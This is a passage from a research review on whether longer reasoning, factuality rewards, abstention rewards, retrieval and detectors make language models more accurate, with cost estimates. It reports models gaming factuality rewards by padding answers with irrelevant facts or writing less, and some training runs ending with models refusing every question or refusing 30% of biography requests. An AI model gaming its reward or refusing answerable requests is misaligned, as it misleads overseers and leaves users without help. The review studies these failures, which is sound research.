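The 2026 tests of long reports mostly vary the amount of research, not the reasoning budget. In the most relevant one, *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write reports with citations and allowed them between 2 and 150 tool calls. A judge then checked whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for.

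| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much information makes it harder for a model to attribute facts correctly. The steady decline fits that conclusion, but their method could have produced part of it. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, their software applies it to every uncited sentence before it. A report that draws on many sources may contain more of the model's own synthesis, which would fail the check even if it were true. The tables also don't give the number of claims. GPT-5.4's starting figure of 78.6% could be 11 claims out of 14, which would make it uncertain by about 20 points, but that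 is too little to explain the fall to 16.7%.

*FS-Researcher* (2026) found more benefit from long research. GPT-5 collected material for three, five or ten rounds before writing, and with more rounds its reports became longer, cited more sources and got better overall ratings. The test used only ten topics, and the ratings measured the quality of the reports, not whether each claim was true, so a report's rating can improve while its citations get worse.

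The evidence on reasoning itself is weaker. OpenAI's browsing test compared GPT-5 thinking with GPT-5 main, which are different models. To isolate the effect of reasoning, an experimenter would have to give one model the same documents at every effort level, so that it couldn't improve its report by searching more.

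## Can training make longer reasoning more truthful?

Chen and colleagues attribute the false facts in reasoning models to training that focused mainly on mathematics and code. In that kind of training, a program usually checks only the result, so a solution with the right final answer earns its reward even if the model wrote something false along the way. If this is the problem, rewarding true statements should help, and several groups have tried it on small open-weight models.

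### Rewards that check only the answer

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) looked for signs of this problem in DeepSeek-R1. They took 200 questions that R1 got wrong and DeepSeek-V3 got right, and traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning. That fits the hypothesis, but the sample included only questions R1 got wrong, so it can't show how often R1's reasoning contained false steps when its answer was right.

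They also offer a mathematical argument. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, anything else earns 0, and the model is right with probability p. When p is small, the model learns nothing from nearly every attempt, and the rare success produces a large jump. The variance of the learning signal, divided by its squared mean, is (1 − p)/p, or 99 when p is 1%. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so training doesn't push it toward a better one. This argument explains how a confident error can survive training. It explains less convincingly why training would create new errors, because that part assumes that trying varied answers leads to hallucination.

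### Invented tools

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, measured fabrication more directly, in models that can call software tools. They wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools, such as a clock to tell the time in a named village, then gave the model either no tools or only an irrelevant one. The model should have admitted that it couldn't help, and a judge counted how often it invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

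| Model | Hallucinated, no tool | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| After training on tool tasks, no reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| After training on tool tasks, with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

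The rates also rose when the researchers trained Qwen2.5 only on GSM8K's word problems, which involve no tools. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because the model can't have learned the behavior from examples of tool use.

Training with and without reasoning is hard to compare directly because the model that reasoned also learned the tool tasks much better. Its score rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other model's reached only 0.28. Relative to the gain in score, invented tools still rose about twice as much with reasoning as without. Simply switching reasoning on had a smaller effect. With 296 requests per test, only Qwen3-8B's increase when given an irrelevant tool is clearly larger than noise.

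The abstract in the 2026 conference proceedings calls the relationship causal, while the full paper mostly describes it as an association. The training evidently caused the rise in Qwen2.5, but it is less certain which part of the training was responsible.

This is suggestive evidence about prose at best. A made-up clock reading is a false statement presented as fact, like the sources gpt-oss-20b made up when it guessed a date. But every request in the test was impossible to fulfil, whereas a model writing a biography has learned at least some of the facts and can leave out the rest. The researchers didn't measure whether the GSM8K training made ordinary text less accurate.

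The researchers also tried to reverse the harm. Telling the model not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered the no-tool rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, lowered it to 55.8%, but the tool score fell from 0.45 to 0.34. The researchers call this trade-off unavoidable, but one run of one method is limited evidence for that claim.

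### A reward for long factual answers

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason about facts. They had Llama 4 generate 7,000 questions that people might really ask. For 3,000 of them, the small model wrote ten answers with reasoning to each question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answer with the highest true rate. They used the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model writes four answers to each question and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

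With F supported claims out of T in total, the reward for an answer is

R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The three terms reward truth, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two.

A model could score well on any one of these terms with a poor answer. It could keep its rate of true claims high by stating one safe fact, or score well on detail by listing facts unrelated to the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version answered that he was an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law. The judge compares answers without looking anything up, so it could rate a fluent false answer as more relevant.

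Checking claims during training also had to be fast. The researchers ran the steps of VeriScore in parallel, which cut the time to check an answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

They then trained versions with different weights. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred a version's answer to the original model's.

| Rewarded | λ | μ | True rate | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
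|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Truth | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Truth, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Truth, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest true rate got the lowest ratings from GPT-4o because it padded its answers with general facts. Chen and colleagues chose the version trained with rewards for truth and relevance as their main model, so their headline result doesn't include the reward for detail.

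Detail increased even when the reward covered only truth. One reason may be the 1 added to T, which lowers the score of very short answers. A single correct claim earns 1/2, while nine correct claims out of ten earn 9/11, or 0.82. Without such a safeguard, models learn to write less. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) reports that response length dropped sharply within a few training steps when a distilled Llama 8B model was rewarded only for supported statements.

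The gains are large, but the trained model is still unreliable on hard subjects. Its true rate on biographies rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half of its claims there remained unsupported. Fine-tuning followed by DPO reached almost the same average true rate (67.8%), but GPT-4o preferred those answers only 37.8% of the time, so the main benefit of GRPO was that its answers stayed useful.

The reasoning traces and the answers both grew longer quickly early in training and then levelled off. The experiment had no version trained with the same reward but without reasoning, so it is unclear whether learning to reason made the model's facts more accurate. Yang and colleagues showed on short questions that training can improve recall without a reasoning trace. But their training did little for the rare facts in SimpleQA, where Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy went from 5.4% to 4.7% and two other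 models also moved by less than one point.

### An attempt to reproduce the gains

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five training methods, including this one. They used a tenth of the published training, which they acknowledge does not test the full method, and updated only a small set of added parameters. The true rate rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on a set of general questions, while the number of supported claims per answer fell by one or two.

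They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and compared the results on the same four test sets. Apart from two results on long answers, no method significantly beat the untrained model. Chen and colleagues' method lowered accuracy by about 18 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In 36% of the biographies written by the model trained with that method, they found supported claims irrelevant to the question. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the true rate by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers.

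So the relevance term doesn't fully prevent padding, at least in a short training run. The published result may still hold with full training, but nobody outside the original team has confirmed it.

### Checking the reasoning sentence by sentence

Chen and colleagues checked only the claims in the answer. Li and Ng's method, FSPO (factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization), also checks the reasoning. It splits the reasoning into sentences and compares each with Wikipedia passages that come with the training question. A sentence scores +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait". The reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. For example, if three sentences are supported, one is contradicted and one is neutral, the average is (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4, and a correct answer raises the reward to 1.4.

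Ordinary GRPO would then make every sentence in a high-scoring response more likely, including the false one. FSPO reverses the adjustment for that sentence, so training makes it less likely even though the answer was right. It also makes a true sentence more likely when the response scored badly.

Li and Ng trained three models on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions that each require several facts. The table shows the percentage of truthful or correct responses before and after training.

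| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 |

The models also got better at mathematics. Their responses were about as long as those of models trained with ordinary GRPO, but their sentences scored higher for factuality, so the improvement didn't depend on changing the length of the reasoning.

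In HaluEval-QA, the model chooses which of two answers is correct, so guessing should score about 50%. Several models scored far below that, and one distilled DeepSeek model got 11.6%. Scores that low suggest many responses didn't contain a usable choice, and some of FSPO's gain may come from learning to give one. None of the three benchmarks measures the accuracy of a long text.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found less benefit from checking the trace. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, they trained MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B with rewards based on the answer alone, on every claim in the trace, or on the model's summary of its own reasoning. Checking every claim took a lot of computation. It helped when the model had a document to work from but lowered accuracy on LongFact. The researchers suspect that the judge penalized tentative ideas that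 the model later corrected. FSPO could have the same problem, since it scores a false idea −1 even if the next sentence rejects it.

The summary worked better, as these results for Qwen3-4B show. The correct claims per answer are calculated from the other two columns.

| Test and reward | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, before training | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 |
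| Biographies, answer only | 5.2 | 52.2% | 2.7 |
| Biographies, summary | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 |
| LongFact, before training | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 |
| LongFact, answer only | 11.2 | 96.2% | 10.8 |
| LongFact, summary | 14.7 | 97.3% | 14.3 |

The model gave more correct facts only when it wrote biographies after training with summaries. In the other cases, it became more accurate by writing much less. The reward favored shorter answers because a long-form answer earned 1 only if every claim was supported, minus at most 0.2 for having too little detail. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims has a 36% chance of containing no errors. An answer with five claims has a 77% chance, so its expected reward is higher even after the full deduction.

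### Traces built from a knowledge graph

Another approach is to give the model better reasoning to imitate. In *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025) asked QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 about 3,500 questions that require several facts, then asked again with relevant paths from Wikidata, a knowledge graph that stores facts as links between entities. With the paths, the share of correct answers rose from 49% to 65%, and the average reasoning trace fell from about 1,400 tokens to 930. A model given the relevant facts apparently needs less reasoning to answer well.

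The researchers then fine-tuned six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on traces with or without the paths. With one attempt per test question, the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters scored as much as ten points higher than their original versions. The difference was much smaller for models with 3 billion parameters or more. Ordinary traces also helped the small models, so the gains can't all be due to the knowledge graph.

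The gains from larger budgets appeared in a separate experiment on the two fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter models. The researchers used budget forcing to test budgets from 256 to 8,192 tokens on 1,000 questions. Accuracy rose up to 2,048 tokens and then levelled off. The models had learned from traces averaging roughly 1,000 tokens or more, so accuracy probably rose at first because the smaller budgets had not let the models finish reasoning.

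Zhang and colleagues report that extra computation improved accuracy by 2–8%, but this figure also covers repeated sampling. When they took the most common of several answers, accuracy peaked at two samples, probably because the scoring counts ties as correct. Two different answers always tie, so one correct answer out of two was enough. A model that is right half the time would score 75% with two independent attempts.

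### Selecting traces with correct facts

Without training a model, Gekhman and colleagues estimated how much its accuracy could gain from better reasoning traces. They took the many answers they had already sampled from Gemini 2.5 Flash and calculated the expected accuracy if only certain traces were kept.

| Traces kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
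| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

On SimpleQA-Verified, two thirds of the gain came from choosing traces that stated any facts, correct or not, and requiring the facts to be correct added only 1.1 points. The total gain is much smaller than the audit's 15-point gap between clean and hallucinated traces, partly because selecting among traces for the same question doesn't change how hard the question is.

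A closed-book model couldn't use the simulation's method, because it relies on the audit's web searches to check which facts are correct. A user with a search tool could look up the answer instead. Gekhman and colleagues suggest using such checks as rewards during training, so that the model would no longer need them when it answers. FSPO is an early example.

### Rewards for abstaining

A model can also learn to abstain when its reasoning hasn't produced a reliable answer. *KARL* (2026) gives direct evidence that ordinary rewards discourage this. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers on Natural Questions, its accuracy rose, but it stopped abstaining altogether and hallucinated often.

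Paying a fixed reward for "I don't know" can also teach a model to abstain too often. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a hard question. Seven are wrong and score 0, and the eighth is an abstention. The abstention scores highest, so training makes it more likely. A smaller reward doesn't help here, because standard GRPO divides each score's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the scores. The abstention ends up 2.6 standard deviations above the average whether it earned 0.1 or 0.9. Once the model abstains in every sample, all the scores are equal and it learns nothing more from that question. *KARL* calls this the "abstention trap" and tries to avoid it by basing the reward on whether the model seems able to answer the question.

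The size of the reward for abstaining matters when some of the answers are correct. Wang and colleagues gave 1 for a correct short answer, 0.1 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, so a guess has a higher expected reward than abstaining if it has more than a 10% chance of being right. Even this low threshold made Qwen3-4B more cautious on SimpleQA, because it could answer only 2.7% of the questions. With the summary reward, its hallucination ratio fell from 70.6% to 13.0% and its accuracy fell to 1.8%. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which raises the threshold to 67%. Some of their KnowRL runs ended with the model always refusing to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining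 reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

Models learn caution faster than they learn facts. When Wang and colleagues trained MiMo-7B, the hallucination ratio on TriviaQA fell steeply in the first 40 steps, and accuracy rose noticeably only after that. *REIN* (2026) tries to make the caution more selective by adding a reflection between the reasoning and the final answer. The model judges whether its draft answer is reliable and earns a reward if that judgment is right, which encourages it to recognize when a long trace has led it to guess.

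Most of this work concerns short answers. The habit of refusing carries over to longer ones, but crudely. Wang and colleagues' Qwen3-4B learned to refuse about 30% of biography requests outright, although a reader would usually prefer a short biography that leaves out the doubtful details. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to that goal. Its method rewards a long answer for covering a checklist of facts and for being truthful, and bases the reward on verified facts that the original model could already state. This gives the model less incentive to add details it never learned.

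## What does extra reasoning cost, and what else would the money buy?

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can decide how much it reasons, what it reads first and whether anything checks the result. All three cost money. At late-2026 rates, a large reasoning budget costs several times as much as the article itself, and some cheaper options have improved accuracy more.

### The price of a 900-word article

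Reasoning tokens cost the same as other output tokens. To calculate a bill, OpenAI multiplies the numbers of input, cached input and output tokens by their separate rates and adds the results. The table gives the cost of a 900-word article, calculated this way from OpenAI's list prices for the GPT-6 series (not the newer GPT-6.2) and the price on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The costs are based on an assumed prompt of 500 tokens and article of 1,200 tokens, although the same text can be a different number of tokens in different models.

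| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | No reasoning | 1,000 reasoning tokens | 10,000 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 6.5¢ | 11.5¢ | 56.5¢ |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 5.2¢ | 9.2¢ | 45.2¢ |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | 1.3¢ | 2.3¢ | 11.3¢ |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.065¢ | 0.115¢ | 0.565¢ |

For all four models, the article costs about 1.8 times as much with 1,000 reasoning tokens as with none, and 8.7 times as much with 10,000. The "no reasoning" price is only a lower limit for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists "low" as the lowest effort level. The same page gives a maximum of 128,000 output tokens, which would cost $6.40.

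Using 10,000 reasoning tokens on GPT-6 Astra adds fifty cents, which hardly matters for one article. For a million articles, it would raise the bill from $65,000 to $565,000. On GPT-6 Luna, the bill would rise from $650 to $5,650. The money could instead go toward a larger model, because GPT-6 Astra with 1,000 reasoning tokens costs about as much as GPT-6 Sol with 10,000.

Reasoning also takes time, since a model generates its tokens one after another. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, the article takes 12 seconds to write, 1,000 reasoning tokens add 10 seconds, and 10,000 add 100 seconds. An extra 100 seconds is a long wait for someone at a screen, but it makes little difference to a bulk job. Saeed and Razniewski generated their large encyclopedia through OpenAI's Batch API, which charged half price in return for a wait of up to 24 hours.

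### What LLMpedia's fact sheets bought

Self-grounding added about 33% to the cost of generating LLMpedia, or $850 per million articles at batch prices. That implies a base cost of roughly $2,600 per million, or a quarter of a cent per article.

With the calibrated prompt and minimal reasoning, the fact sheets cut the share of claims that were false from 4.5% to 3.4%. If each article has ten claims, that means about 110,000 fewer false claims per million articles, each costing less than a cent to avoid. But if the judge in the ablation counted missing evidence as contradiction, as seems likely, the real number could be closer to 11,000, at about eight cents each.

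The true rate, which doesn't depend on that distinction, rose from 89.7% to 93.7%. That would mean 400,000 more claims that Wikipedia confirms, at about a fifth of a cent each. These estimates assume the gains would hold for the more obscure subjects of a full run. They also cover only ten claims per article, and articles averaging 885 words contain more.

Low reasoning effort used extra tokens and made the articles worse. With the calibrated prompt and no fact sheet, it raised the false rate to 7.0%, which adds 250,000 false claims by the same calculation.

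### Thinking or reading in ListQA

Reasoning gave better value when the task was to recall a list. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models, without outside sources, on 9,045 questions that each have several correct answers, such as which Academy Awards a film won. A program pairs each item in the model's list with the most similar item in the reference list, and GPT-OSS-120B judges whether the two match. The score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of listed items that are right) and recall (the share of reference items that the model found). For *All Quiet on the Western Front*, one Qwen model listed all four awards the film had won and one it hadn't, for a score of 0.89.

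The researchers ran eight models with thinking on and off, and gave some models the Wikipedia page that contained the answer. These are the results for five of the eight, as percentages:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Given the page | Correct list format, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 | 36.2 | 75.8 | 64.1 → 60.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.7 | 38.3 | – | 76.4 → 70.3 |
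| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 37.9 | 84.7 | 78.3 → 66.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 18.9 | 23.5 | – | 82.2 → 95.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 18.7 | 80.5 | 54.3 → 74.9 |

All eight models improved with thinking, by 2.7 to 9.2 points, and with so many questions these gains are larger than sampling noise. Better formatting may explain part of the improvement in the Qwen and Gemma models, because the program can only score items it can separate. The other three models improved even though their formatting got worse.

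Thinking also raised precision, the share of listed items that were correct. By a simpler measure that ignores formatting, it rose from 43.7% to 52.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 45.6% to 50.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. This is the opposite of what happened in LLMpedia, perhaps because each question here determines which facts belong in the answer and the prompt forbids extra information.

For one question, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to list the players on a regional all-tournament team in college basketball, with their colleges and student status. Without thinking, it listed four college teams. With thinking, it correctly named four of the six players and added one who wasn't on the team.

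Using more tokens didn't reliably improve accuracy. The increase in tokens from turning thinking on varied by orders of magnitude between models, and the models with the largest increases weren't the ones that improved most. Of the four models for which Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran counted reasoning tokens separately, Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort scored highest, at 60.7, and used the fewest tokens. Gemini 3 Flash at high effort scored 56.4, and nearly all its tokens were reasoning. Because these are different models, the comparison is better evidence of the knowledge stored in Gemini 3.1 Pro than of the best effort level. A larger model can also replace thinking, since GPT-5.4 without thinking scored 36.5, about the same as GPT-5.4 mini with it.

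Reading the right page helped far more than thinking. Reading raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 50 points, while thinking raised it by three. For Gemma 4 31B, the gains were 64 points from reading and fewer than three from thinking. This is the best case for reading, because the models received the exact page each question came from. A real system has to find the page first, and sometimes no such page exists.

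Giving the model documents to read is also cheap. An output token costs five times as much as an input token on all four models in the price table, so the price of 1,000 reasoning tokens covers 5,000 tokens of documents. To search for the documents, OpenAI charges an extra $10 per 1,000 web searches, or one cent each, and bills the retrieved text as ordinary tokens. One cent buys 200 reasoning tokens on GPT-6 Astra, 1,000 on GPT-6 Sol and 20,000 on GPT-6 Luna. A search therefore costs little compared with a long reasoning trace on GPT-6 Astra, but on GPT-6 Luna it costs more than writing the whole article with 10,000 reasoning tokens.

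### Asking the same model again

A model can also read its own earlier work or answers from other copies of itself. Experiments on this mostly use mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so they are only indirect evidence about factual prose.

In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) tested debate, in which several copies of a model read each other's answers and then revise their own. Each copy had a fixed window of tokens for both reading and thinking. With n copies and messages of m tokens on average,

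room to think = window − question − overhead − (n − 1) × m

Suppose the window is 1,200 tokens, the question and overhead take 200, and each message takes 250. Two copies then have 750 tokens each for thinking, but four copies have only 250 each.

The researchers compared debate with a majority vote among copies of a model that read only the question. They tested five open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and 980 combinations of window size and group size. The vote was at least as accurate as debate in 93% of the combinations. It was significantly better in 57%, and debate was in 0.5%. The gap was widest in the smallest windows and nearly disappeared in large ones.

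GPT-6 Astra's window holds just over a million tokens of input and output combined, so window size is rarely a problem for a model like it. More importantly, Nguyen and colleagues found no reliable gain in ability from reading another copy's answer, even with the room to think held constant. A copy can't write anything the model couldn't have written itself, whereas a Wikipedia page may contain facts the model never learned. LLMpedia's fact sheets show that a model's own notes can still help, perhaps because the model writes them before the article instead of using them to revise a finished answer.

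Voting is hard to apply to articles. A mathematics problem has one final answer to compare across attempts, but two biographies of the same person contain dozens of claims in different words. Voting would require matching the claims across several drafts, and five drafts cost five times as much as one.

The model could also use the tokens to check its first answer. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared this with allowing a longer first attempt. Qwen3-4B had up to 4,096 tokens for a short attempt and 8,192 for a long one. In a selective version of the checking, a small classifier selected which answers to check.

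| Test and method | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, short attempt | 59.0% | 4,313 | – |
| MATH500, short attempt, check everything | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| MATH500, short attempt, selective check | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| MATH500, long attempt | 76.0% | 5,124 | – |
| CommonsenseQA, short attempt | 76.5% | 2,234 | – |
| CommonsenseQA, short attempt, check everything | 72.3% | 4,794 | 5.9% |
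| CommonsenseQA, vote among five attempts | 78.4% | 11,343 | 1.6% |

On the MATH500 mathematics problems, allowing a longer first attempt was about as accurate as selective checking and used 28% fewer tokens. Many short attempts had reached their token limit before finishing. Dip and colleagues therefore advise developers to set the token budget for the first attempt properly before adding checks.

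Checking lowered accuracy by about four points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Of the tests used, it most resembles factual recall, though not very closely. When a model checks a fact without any evidence, it relies on the same memory that produced the answer, and it may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### When the checker reasons

A separate model, or detector, can check a text against documents. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detectors work better when they reason first. The detector reads a question, a document and an answer, and gives a probability that the answer contains something the document doesn't support. It flags the answer if that probability is above a threshold set by the user. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct answers.

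The choice of threshold matters a great deal when most claims are true. At the default threshold, a fine-tuned detector with 8 billion parameters caught 82.9% of the hallucinations when it reasoned, but it also flagged 17.3% of the correct answers. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, it caught only 35.4%. If the detector did equally well on 10,000 claims from an encyclopedia, 500 of them false, the results would be:

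| Threshold | False claims caught | True claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 415 of 500 | 1,644 of 9,500 |
| At most 1% false alarms | 177 of 500 | 95 of 9,500 |

At the default threshold, four out of five flags would be false alarms. An editor who has to look up every flagged claim might prefer the stricter threshold, even though it misses most of the errors.

Reasoning usually made detectors more accurate overall, but under the 1% limit they usually caught fewer errors with it than without it. The clearest figures come from a related task, detecting unsafe text, where a fine-tuned model caught 40.0% of the unsafe examples without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

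Chegini and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Without reasoning, the unsafe-text detector gave many moderate probabilities, especially when it was wrong. With reasoning, most of its probabilities were below 10% or above 90%, including many of the wrong ones. In one case, the probability a model gave that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% at the start of its reasoning to 99% by the end. Raising the threshold can't remove a false alarm with a probability that high. The pattern resembles gpt-oss-20b's growing certainty about 2005, but here the researchers measured the probability at every step.

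Questions about COVID-19 were one exception. On these, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without it, under the same 1% limit. Averaging the probabilities from the two modes raised the figure to 79.2%, and on the other sets of questions the average usually did about as well as the better mode. Averaging requires running the detector twice, but the run without reasoning adds little to the cost.

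The method also needs the probability that the model assigns to its verdict. When QwQ-32B wrote its confidence as a number instead, it caught far fewer unsafe texts under the 1% limit without reasoning, and slightly fewer with reasoning. All the detectors were open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, so current commercial models could behave differently.

### Thinking only when recall fails

If reasoning helps mainly when a model can't recall a fact directly, the cheapest plan would be to reason only about those facts. In Calderon and colleagues' results, GPT-5 directly recalled 61.6% of the facts in WikiProfile. With a signal that perfectly identified the other 38.4%, it would need to reason only about those, and reasoning would recover 56% of them. Even with the same perfect signal, GPT-5 mini would need to reason about 56.5% of the facts and would recover only 36% of those.

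No signal exists for choosing which factual claims to check, and the one that works in mathematics is unlikely to help. In the experiments by Dip and colleagues, simple features, such as whether the first attempt had finished, selected answers to check almost as well as a trained language model did. On the GSM8K math problems, 38 of the 1,319 first attempts had run out of tokens, and checking those raised their accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6%, but checking the completed attempts lowered their accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. A wrong birth date usually appears in a complete, fluent sentence, so the length or ending of the text doesn't show that the date is wrong.

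A model's own "I don't know" is a more natural signal. A user could ask for a quick answer, allow the model to abstain, and pay for reasoning only when it does. But longer reasoning can do the most harm on those questions, because the model may replace its abstention with a wrong answer, as gpt-oss-20b often did in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. For such a model, searching after an abstention might be better than thinking for longer.

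Disagreement between several quick answers could also show that recall has failed. Five answers of 20 tokens each cost a tenth as much as 1,000 reasoning tokens, but comparing them wouldn't catch an error that the model repeats every time. Checking the model's probability for its first answer is cheaper still. The results of Chegini and colleagues suggest reading that probability before any reasoning, while it still separates doubtful cases from clear ones. But they tested judgments about supplied text, not recall.

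Another difficulty with articles is that nobody has listed the questions in advance. A system could write a draft with little or no reasoning, turn the doubtful claims into questions, and use extra reasoning or web searches only for those. On GPT-6 Sol, 500 reasoning tokens for each of five claims would cost 2.5 cents, and a web search for each would cost five cents plus the tokens for the results. None of these studies tested such a system on encyclopedia articles, and it would still miss any false claim that the model didn't flag as doubtful.
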